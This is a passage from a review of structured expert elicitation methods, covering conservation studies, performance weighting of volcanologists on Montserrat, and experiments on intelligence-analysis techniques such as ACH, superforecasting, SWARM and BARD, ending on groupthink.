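| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

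None of these correlations is statistically significant, but in groups this small a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant, so a weaker relationship could be missed. Most of the correlations are negative, and their average, weighted by the number of experts, is about −0.18 in both rounds. If that reflects a real effect, status accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Reputation may therefore carry a little information, but far too little to justify relying on the most eminent person available.

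Burgman and colleagues also report that the group average did at least about as well as the best-regarded person in every workshop but one, where that person did slightly better. This comparison favours the group because it uses the individual's answers from before discussion and the group's average from after it. The reef study compared groups and individuals in the same round, and six of the eight groups were more accurate than 75% of individuals. A few individuals still beat their groups, but an organiser could not have identified them from their backgrounds.

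Knowledge can even hurt calibration by leading people to give narrower intervals. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and university students for intervals on questions about the IT industry and the students' university. People's intervals were centred closer to the truth on the subject they knew, but were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

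Making the group much larger didn't help. When Hemming and colleagues pooled all 58 people who finished, the error in round two was 0.029, no better than the typical small group's 0.027, and the pooled intervals contained the truth 69% of the time in both rounds. In a group of five to nine, most individual errors may already cancel out, leaving the errors members share.

### Does the four-step question reduce overconfidence?

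IDEA's four-step question lets experts choose their own confidence level. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) makes the case for this. In two of its studies, 21 and 24 experts in epidemiology and public health predicted rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted marine invertebrate populations. Across all three, 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time.

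An 80% interval that contains the truth 68% of the time is still overconfident, but earlier results were much worse. McKenzie and colleagues report that people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth only about half the time. Those earlier studies used different people and questions, so the second and third studies offer a fairer test. They compared the four-step question with a three-point version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

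A newer set of experiments tested whether it matters that the question asks for the extremes before the best guess. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, analysed answers from 550 members of the public in the United States and Canada. They randomly assigned people to give their best estimate first or last, on questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. The order had no significant effect on calibration. Depending on the experiment and the order, 80% intervals contained the truth only about 60% to 68% of the time.

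Giving the best estimate last reduced the average error slightly, from about 22 percentage points to 20. Only one of nine separate tests showed a significant effect on accuracy, although the three experiments combined suggest a small effect. Mandel and colleagues argue that organisers who only want more accurate best estimates could make better use of the extra questions, for example by asking for several logically related probabilities and adjusting them until they are consistent.

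Paid volunteers on an internet survey may not think about extremes as hard as an ecologist would, so the order of the questions could matter more for experts. The experiments also didn't test the original finding, because all the participants chose their own confidence level. For now, the evidence is better for letting experts choose that level than for asking the questions in a particular order, and neither removes the need for a second round.

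### What does the second round add?

Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops. In two of them, half the participants formed a rough control group that saw other people's estimates but did not discuss them before answering again. Excluding this group made no important difference to the results. This hints that seeing the estimates may help even without discussion, but the team published no direct comparison of the two halves. Because everyone saw some feedback, the workshops, like the reef study, can't rule out the possibility that people improved just by reconsidering their answers.

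The improvement recurs in a very different field. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people used IDEA to judge whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. After feedback and discussion, 80% of individuals moved towards the correct answer.

A second round can be slow when there is a lot to estimate. McBride, Garnett and colleagues (2012), in *Structured elicitation of expert judgments for threatened species assessment*, asked 16 experts for up to 125 judgments on each of nine Australian birds. The experts worked mostly by email, saw one another's answers, discussed the differences and revised. The process took nearly six months, and experts spent an average of at least an hour per bird on the first round alone. Some answers converged in the second round, but about 2% of estimates still did not overlap. The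 exercise helped identify ambiguous definitions and real disagreements between experts. It couldn't show that the revised estimates were more accurate, because nobody knows a bird's true risk of extinction. McBride and colleagues consider this much work worthwhile for prominent or disputed cases, but think it may be too slow for the rest.

The conservation evidence supports asking a group instead of one well-credentialed expert, and letting its members revise their estimates once after seeing one another's. The reef study did this in five weeks with little more than a conference call, emails and PDF forms. About a quarter of its participants dropped out, so Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to recruit 10 to 12 people for each group so that enough remain for the second round.

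## What has volcanology learned about weighting experts by their record?

Volcanologists sometimes have to advise on an evacuation before they have the data to settle their disagreements. In 1902 an eruption on the Caribbean island of Martinique killed as many as 29,000 people. When a volcano on nearby Guadeloupe became restless in 1976, officials were determined to avoid a repeat and ordered an evacuation that lasted several months, but the major eruption never came. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how scientists argued in public with one another, journalists and politicians at the height of the crisis. Afterwards many people, including other scientists, attacked their advice, and volcanology lost credibility.

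Even a small chance of losing a town can justify an evacuation, so evacuating isn't necessarily a mistake if no eruption follows. But officials who hear only rival opinions have no estimate of the risk to weigh against the cost of moving everyone. In 1994 Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use the Classical Model in future crises, which would give more weight to experts who did better on seed questions. Aspinall advocates the method, so he is not a neutral witness to what went wrong on Guadeloupe. No protocol could have stopped the scientists from talking to the press, but this one could have given officials a combined estimate and a record of how the group reached it.

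### Montserrat

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a Caribbean island of about 12,000 people, became active after 400 quiet years. Aspinall and colleagues soon began using the Classical Model there, the first use of a formal elicitation procedure in a volcanic emergency. More than 70 scientists and technicians monitored the volcano over the next decade, and nearly all of them took part in the elicitation. They included local technicians, who often dealt with the eruption more directly than visiting scientists did. Aspinall thinks a traditional hierarchy would have ignored the technicians' views.

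The organisers hurriedly wrote a small set of seed questions in the first weeks. One was about the percentage of deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash, and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. The organisers wanted to test how well people reasoned about volcanic hazards, not how much science they knew.

Under the standard calculation, the highest weight on Montserrat was 48,000 times the lowest. An organiser can narrow this gap by running the calibration test as if there had been fewer seed questions, which makes it less harsh. In the earlier illustration, expert E's calibration score was about 460 times expert F's. If the organiser runs the test as if there had been only a third of the ten questions, E's score rises to 0.96 and F's to 0.17, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. On Montserrat, the same adjustment cut the ratio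 between the highest and lowest weights to 27 to 1.

People who commission an elicitation often find milder weights easier to accept, but these make the combined forecast vaguer because it has to reflect more of the experts' extreme values. Aspinall also prefers a cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke (2008) comments in *Response to discussants* that this is not really consistent with the theory behind the scores but has worked well in practice.

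Montserrat's experts used discussion as well as weights. At a meeting in December 1997, they debated the evidence on a question before answering it individually. If their answers differed widely, they could debate the question again and revise their answers. The forecasts therefore can't show how much the weights contributed and how much came from discussion.

The team set out many of its forecasts as event trees, which split the future into steps. With made-up numbers, experts might give a 60% chance that the volcano's lava dome keeps growing, a 30% chance that a growing dome has a large collapse, and a 20% chance that a large collapse sends a pyroclastic flow towards inhabited areas. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6%. Experts who would struggle to judge this figure directly may have good evidence about each step. However, an event tree, like the oyster-parasite model, includes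 only the possibilities that somebody thought of.

### What officials received, and what the volcano did

Early in the crisis, the volcanologists could give officials guidance within two hours, including the percentage chance of a violent explosion, according to *The Cooke Method* (2010), Resources for the Future's summary of an article Aspinall wrote for *Nature*. Fuller risk assessments began in December 1997 and later took place about every six months. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) briefly describes them, drawing on the pair's longer review of 1997 to 2011. The experts typically estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios, usually for the year ahead. A computer simulation then combined these probabilities with census data to estimate how many people might die.

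Officials received a short report and a full technical one. A popular chart gave people's risk of being killed by the volcano in the next year as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, beside the risks of everyday hazards and jobs. Another chart showed the probabilities of different death tolls and how much a larger evacuation zone would reduce those probabilities. The public version of the event tree usually left out the experts' uncertainty ranges, because the scientists thought these would make it harder to understand.

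The assessments' influence on decisions is difficult to judge. Aspinall and Wadge write that few if any changes to the zone boundaries can be linked directly to the panel's advice, although most were consistent with it. The island's volcano observatory gave officials separate day-to-day guidance, and officials had no formal way to tell the panel the reasons for their decisions. A pyroclastic flow killed 19 people in June 1997, when several people were inside the exclusion zone. When Aspinall and Wadge wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since, and they credit the access restrictions with preventing deaths from several later flows.

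They also compared 110 of the panel's probabilities with what happened, using the Brier skill score. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation Case Histories*, explains that this measures how much better a forecast does than some reference forecast:

Skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the reference)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and any forecast with a positive score did better than the reference. Of the 110 forecasts, 75 were about events that could kill people, and 83% of those 75 did better than an "uninformed" baseline.

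The strength of this result depends on the baseline. If the panel gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.01. Against a baseline of 50%, which scores 0.25, the panel's skill is 0.96. Against a baseline of 10%, taken from how often such events have happened before, its skill is zero. Counting successes also doesn't show how badly the other 17% went. Aspinall and Wadge compared the panel with an uninformed forecast, not with an equal-weighted average of the same experts, so their result supports asking volcanologists but provides little evidence about weighting them.

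The panel's list of scenarios also proved reliable. By 2014, no hazard had surprised the scientists or been larger than they had allowed for. This was easier because they already knew most of what could happen from other volcanoes of the same type.

### What can one eruption show?

Many elicited probabilities concern a single event, and one outcome is weak evidence of calibration. Whakaari/White Island is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that tour companies used to visit. GNS Science, the institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, had asked its volcanologists for probabilities of an eruption there and used them to help decide when its staff could safely do fieldwork. The volcano erupted on 9 December 2019, three weeks after GNS Science had raised the alert to the highest level short of an eruption. Of the 47 people on the island, 22 died.

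A single eruption favours whichever panel gave it the highest probability. If one panel had given a 10% chance of an eruption that month and another had given 1%, someone who had trusted them equally should favour the first by ten to one after the eruption, because it was ten times as probable on the first panel's figure. A third panel that had said 90% would do nine times better than the first, even if it said 90% every month and was nearly always wrong.

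The outcome can't show that the 10% panel was badly calibrated either, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Only a forecast of 0% would have been proved wrong. Testing the panel properly takes many forecasts. If it gives a 10% chance of an eruption in each of 50 separate months, about five of those months should have eruptions, and the chance of none is only 0.5%. If it gives 1% each time, the chance of none is about 60%, so four years without an eruption would be little evidence of whether its forecasts were accurate.

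### Do the weights work on new questions?

Because the events that matter are often rare or far in the future, tests of performance weighting usually rely on the seed questions. Delft University of Technology, where Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, kept a database of studies that had used it. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) presented results from the first 45. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In 32 of those 33, performance weighting scored better than equal weighting on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

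Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Using the same questions to set the weights and to test the method can make luck look like skill. Suppose ten people answer ten true-or-false questions by tossing a coin. The best of them will typically get seven or eight right. An organiser who gives that person all the weight and checks the result on the same questions will see 70% or 80% accuracy. On ten new questions, the same person would get five right on average.

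Out-of-sample testing avoids this by setting the weights on some questions and testing them on others. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would still come out ahead in 9 or more studies by chance about one time in five.

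Cooke objected that leaving out a question shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who predict coin tosses. One always gives heads an 80% chance and the other always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the organiser leaves out one tail, the first expert's forecasts fit the remaining five heads and four tails four times as well as the second's. The first expert therefore gets 80% of the weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32% when the forecast is tested on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head instead lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%.

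This is a problem when experts are closely matched, but the example makes it look worse than it often is. With eight heads and two tails, leaving out one toss would barely change the weights.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half, using each half to set the experts' weights and the other to test them. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. But Lin and Cheng left out one question at a time in 40 of the Delft studies and found no significant difference between the methods, though Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

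Colson and Cooke then ran a more thorough test. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) updated this result and found that performance weighting did better in 42 of 49 studies.

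These results answer much of Clemen's objection. Performance weighting usually keeps some advantage on new questions of the same kind, although the advantage is smaller than in the original scores. The inventor of the method co-wrote both analyses, but the data are public and others can check them.

### How large is the gain?

The overall score in these tests is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Across the 33 studies, performance weighting typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weighting on the questions that set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on the questions left out. In the 49-study update, the ratio on the left-out questions was 1.6.

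Performance weighting improves on equal weighting by giving narrower intervals, not better calibration. In the update, the average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. But performance weighting was about twice as informative as equal weighting in the 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues say that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% interval.

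That helps an official who has to choose between two evacuation plans and can't do much with a very wide range. Someone who mainly fears an outcome outside the range might reasonably prefer equal weighting. Poor calibration is also hard to detect with this test, because it often leaves only two or three questions to score. When Colson and Cooke held back half the questions instead, performance weighting still won in 22 of 33 studies, but its typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.3.

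Results varied widely between studies. In one, performance weighting scored more than seven times as high as equal weighting on new questions. In another, named San Diego, it scored 1.7 times as high as equal weighting on the questions that set the weights, but less than half as high on new ones. Clemen's question was about this failure, which an organiser would have missed by checking only the questions that set the weights.

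The method does best when the panel includes an excellent expert. In the update, its average advantage was a factor of 2.0 in studies where all the weight went to a single expert and 1.4 in the others. Such experts were scarce, however, and about three quarters of the 530 experts in the update were so badly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject them.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they created 1,000 shuffled panels by randomly redistributing the answers to each question among the panel's members, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. Seed questions therefore detect real differences between experts,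 which reputation and experience mostly failed to do in the conservation studies.

Weighting matters less to an organiser who only needs a best estimate. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians typically produced 1.65 times the error of a performance-weighted combination of their full distributions, and 1.46 times the error of an equal-weighted combination. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining their distributions instead of averaging their medians. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

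### When does a record carry over?

All these tests use some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions, but organisers need seed questions to predict performance on the questions they care about. Aspinall writes that seed questions should closely resemble those questions, so that an expert's record is relevant.

Montserrat's seed questions met this condition only loosely. An expert might know roughly how many people pyroclastic flows have killed, and judge well how uncertain that figure is, but have little idea whether a particular dome will collapse in the next six months. Aspinall concedes that calibration is harder to justify for volcanic hazards than for a more precisely defined field such as meteorology. Asking volcanologists to forecast the next month's earthquakes or gas emissions at the same volcano, and scoring them when the measurements arrive, would be a closer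 match.

Hanea and colleagues point out that the evidence for performance weighting comes from questions about measurable quantities, such as a cost or a concentration, and not from questions about the probability of a single event. Many of the most important questions on Montserrat were about single events, as are most questions about catastrophes. An expert who gives good intervals for next month's gas emissions may still be poor at judging a 1% chance of a disaster, and the same doubt applies to weighting AI experts by their short-run forecasts. If the only available seed questions are a poor match for the target questions, equal weights are easier to defend than performance weights.

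## What has intelligence analysis learned about imposing structure on reasoning?

The protocols described so far mostly control how organisers collect and combine answers. Montserrat's volcanologists had to give their estimates in a set form, but they could reach those estimates however they liked. A protocol can also set out how experts should reason, including which explanations to list, how to weigh the evidence and how to turn it into a conclusion. Intelligence agencies have tried both kinds of structure, and researchers have tested both, sometimes on working analysts.

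### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and relevant evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the result.

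Suppose someone has stolen research files from an AI company. An analyst might fill in the matrix like this:

| Evidence | Criminal gang | Foreign spies | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief used a valid password | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody has demanded a ransom | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gangs sell one another this type of malware | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| The login came from abroad while all staff were in the office | 1 | 1 | −2 |
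| The thief also took customers' card details | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The password fits all three explanations, so the analyst removes it from the evidence. The analyst judges foreign spies the most likely culprits because they have the least evidence against them. The analyst then checks whether this conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, reports the conclusion, and lists future events that would confirm or undermine it.

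The stolen card details are a strong clue that a gang was responsible, but they don't affect the ranking because they don't contradict any of the explanations. If the analyst added up all the remaining ratings, the gang would lead the spies by 3 to 1. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, suggest that the rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a single fact can rarely rule out an explanation for a particular event.

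ACH also has no step for base rates, or how often each explanation is true in similar cases. If gangs commit 90 such thefts for every 5 by spies, and the evidence as a whole is four times as probable with spies as the culprits, the odds are 90 to 20 in favour of the gang, although the matrix points to the spies.

Small differences in how analysts use the scale can also change the answer. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and three count more strongly against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. One gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. Another gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so the explanations tie at −5. The third, who rarely uses −2, gives B three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

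### Does it improve analysts' judgment?

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most early in their careers. They randomly chose half to take a half-day ACH course and then apply the technique to a problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written work from the same experiment, so the two papers count as one test.

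The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. If the characteristics are independent, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

| Measure | Used ACH | Did not use ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
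| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Took account of the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of each clue's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

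Neither group did much better than chance at choosing the tribe. The analysts who did not use ACH had a lower average error, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small benefit of ACH to a substantial harm. ACH did help analysts see which clues were useful, but those who judged the clues well were no more accurate than the rest of the ACH group, perhaps because the technique's crude scoring rule made poor use of that information.

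Only 5 of the 25 people in the ACH group followed that rule and relied on the negative ratings alone, while 19 used both supporting and contradicting evidence. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agency teaches ACH, which may differ from what would happen if analysts followed it exactly. It also can't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, because the problem named all four tribes and almost everyone in both groups listed them.

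There was also little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. Among analysts whose method was clear, 1 of 25 in the ACH group and 4 of 20 in the other group relied only on supporting evidence. In a later test with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, none of whom used ACH for the task, 66% weighed evidence on both sides and 19% relied only on supporting evidence.

A 2019 experiment used a more realistic problem, adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. It tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to weigh information differently depending on when it arrived. But the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a useful one.

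Some evidence suggests that structure helps beginners. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004) that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without experience of analysis but not in those with it. They tested only 24 people, and the experienced ones were less biased to begin with.

The newest test concerns expert witnesses, who may favour whichever side hired them. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with some knowledge of the field to assess a witness's credibility on behalf of the defence, the prosecution or the court. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the witness than those working for the prosecution. Using ACH made no significant difference. The comparison group also had to consider alternative explanations, though less formally,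 so the study mainly tested whether the matrix adds anything to that.

### What is the case for using it anyway?

Intelligence agencies call step-by-step methods like ACH "structured analytic techniques". They adopted these methods more widely after failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and misjudging Iraq's weapons. A 2004 US law required their use. According to Mandel and colleagues, an official US handbook from 2009 calls ACH "highly effective" with large amounts of data but cites no evidence for this.

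Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock criticised this lack of testing in 2018. They also argued that a technique can push analysts from one bias into its opposite, and that vague steps can make analysts' judgments less consistent. Mandel also co-wrote both papers on the tribe experiment, so the criticism and much of the evidence come from overlapping groups of researchers. But RAND also reports that agencies have made little effort to find out whether the techniques improve analysis.

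RAND also compared a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those written with the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. This finding is more relevant to identifying hazards than the tribe experiment is. But the analysts weren't randomly assigned to use the techniques, and those who chose them may already have been more thorough or had more time.

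Defenders of structured methods also value the record they leave. Heuer's chapter on the technique, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends it for controversial issues on which analysts want to show what they considered and how they reached their judgment. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that such a record lets reviewers check an assessment and learn from it as events develop, even if any gain in accuracy is modest.

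A record of an analyst's reasoning is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of the 25 analysts in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) group reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning could be checked reached conclusions that matched it. A reviewer who trusted the matrix would therefore often have misunderstood why an ACH analyst reached a conclusion. Organisers who want a record should ask experts to explain any mismatch between the form and their final answer.

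### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Organisers can also let analysts reason as they like and correct their probabilities afterwards. The four tribe probabilities should have added up to 100%, so Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers by the smallest amount needed to reach that total. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each falls by five points. The adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers reduced it to 9, and averaging just three analysts' answers achieved most of that further gain.

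These improvements look less impressive when compared with very simple answers. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points. Repeating the tribes' population shares would have produced an error of 9.5, nearly as good as all 50 analysts combined, without using any of the 12 clues. Averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, though only the latter improved the ranking of the tribes. For a problem like this, reminding people to start from the base rates might help more than a matrix or a larger panel.

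### Are analysts' forecasts well calibrated?

Analysts do much better in their ordinary work than the tribe experiment might suggest. In a 2014 paper, Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, and they were well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, in that events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

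The conservation experts had the opposite problem, since their intervals tended to be too narrow. The tasks aren't directly comparable, because the Canadian analysts judged events and could choose which forecasts to put in their reports. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that in Tetlock's earlier research, experts forecasting political events up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

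An organiser can correct underconfidence by moving probabilities towards 0% or 100%. One common formula replaces a probability p with:

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a is above 1, forecasts become more extreme. If a is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, while a forecast of 50% stays the same. Mandel and Barnes found that recalibrating the analysts' forecasts removed much of their underconfidence. The same correction would make an overconfident panel's forecasts worse, so the organiser first needs a record showing which way the experts err, which few panels on AI have.

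### Training, teams and superforecasters

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) recommended that analysts learn methods that behavioural scientists had rigorously evaluated. The same year, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched a forecasting tournament between university teams. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and others.

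The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, which let it test several kinds of structure separately. One was training, which gave forecasters advice rather than a fixed sequence of steps. They learned, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. If an untrained group scored 0.20, that improvement would lower its score to between about 0.18 and 0.19. The gain is modest, but the training took less than an hour.

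Working in teams also improved accuracy. Members shared information and debated their reasons online, but each made an individual forecast, and the project combined the forecasts with a formula, much as in IDEA.

The project then selected the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. The superforecasters stayed well ahead of the others on the next year's questions. This is a stronger test of selection by track record than most studies of the Classical Model, because people were selected on one large set of questions and scored on another. The comparison can't show how much of their later success came from talent, because they also gained excellent teammates.

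*The psychology of intelligence analysis* followed 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Skill was fairly consistent over time. Better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds, and they updated their forecasts more often. As with seed questions, skill at forecasting events that resolve soon may not carry over to an unprecedented disaster. Participants were also not asked to list dangers missing from the tournament's questions.

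*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that agencies should connect such forecasting methods more closely to structured analytic techniques. For example, agencies could use a structured technique to list the possible explanations or scenarios, then collect the probabilities separately, without a scoring rule like ACH's.

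### SWARM and BARD

IARPA's next attempt, the CREATE programme, combined structured techniques with crowdsourcing. IARPA wanted software that would let analysts in different places work together to assess evidence and challenge assumptions. It funded four academic teams, two of which took nearly opposite approaches.

The University of Melbourne built SWARM, an online platform that left teams largely free to decide how to work. Team members wrote rival analyses of a problem and commented on and rated one another's work. The team then developed a favoured analysis into a report. The project's leader, Tim van Gelder, told GCN (2017), a publication about government technology, that SWARM "requires ongoing disagreement" and that consensus was not its main aim.

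Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote using the SWARM software with reports the analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods. The SWARM reports were better reasoned by 1.37 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91% of the ordinary ones. This large difference combines the effects of the software and of working in a group. The study graded the quality of the reasoning, and a well-reasoned report can still reach a false conclusion.

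Monash University's BARD was much more prescriptive. It led groups through building a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each item has a table of probabilities. For example, an arrow might connect a computer intrusion to a security alarm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an intrusion on a given night, and the alarm goes off on 90% of nights with an intrusion and 20% of nights without one. If the alarm goes off, the chance of an intrusion is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. If the analysts then learn that a faulty update raised the chance of a false alarm that night from 20% to 80%, the figure falls to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.72), or 11%. The software does this arithmetic, which people often get wrong in their heads.

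BARD's groups also used a form of Delphi to share and revise their models. In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), the Monash team randomly assigned 256 people to work either in one of 25 groups using BARD or alone with ordinary office software. Everyone had five weeks to solve three problems designed to have correct answers and tempting wrong ones. The BARD groups did better on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

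This comparison also mixes the effects of software and teamwork. In an earlier experiment that helps separate them, people working alone with BARD beat a control group by about 0.8 standard deviations, so building the network seems to help even without colleagues. However, the problems suited the method because they contained everything the solvers needed, whereas a group modelling a real danger has to decide what belongs in the network and where the probabilities come from.

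Neither study tested SWARM against BARD. Their results can't be used to rank the platforms either, because one study graded professional analysts' reports, the other graded solutions to probability puzzles, and the two used different comparison groups.

Another CREATE team directly compared lighter and heavier structure. In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021) had people reason without help, with a technique that fixed the order of steps, or with the team's own system, TRACE, which let them use its tools in any order. People reasoned best with TRACE. However, the team was testing its own system, and the fixed technique was not ACH, since it had no matrix and counted supporting evidence. Still, the result fits what the British analysts did when they ignored ACH's scoring rule and used all the evidence. An organiser who wants experts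 to reason more carefully can offer them a checklist, a reminder about base rates or a diagram, and let them depart from it when it doesn't suit the problem.

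## When does discussion cause groupthink, and when does it help?

Forecasters in IARPA's tournament did better when they worked in teams, but discussion can also lead groups to make bad decisions. In 1961 President Kennedy and his advisers approved an invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles, and Cuban forces defeated the exiles at the Bay of Pigs within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis studied this and other policy failures, and in 1972 he blamed them on groupthink. In his account, members of a close-knit group value agreement so highly that they keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who objects. He thought this was most likely when the group was isolated and under stress, and when its leader had already announced a preference.

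The evidence for the causal claims in Janis's theory of groupthink is patchy. Janis knew how each of his cases had ended, which makes it easy to find groupthink in the failures. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that such cases show that conformity can make a group neglect what its members know, but don't show that groups are wise only when their members stay independent. M. L. Flowers tested the theory on groups of students in 1977. Groups whose leader pushed a solution from the start proposed fewer alternatives and used fewer of the available facts. Cohesion, which Janis considered the main cause of groupthink, made no clear difference, and later experiments haven't consistently supported its role either.

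Pressure to conform is real, though. In 1951 Solomon Asch found that people would give an obviously wrong answer to a simple question after everyone else had given it. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955 and found that answering anonymously reduced conformity but did not eliminate it. Anonymity removes the fear of disapproval but not the thought that others may know better, which is often a good reason to change one's mind. Researchers have learned more by testing specific ways discussion can mislead a group than by testing groupthink as a whole.

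### Following earlier speakers

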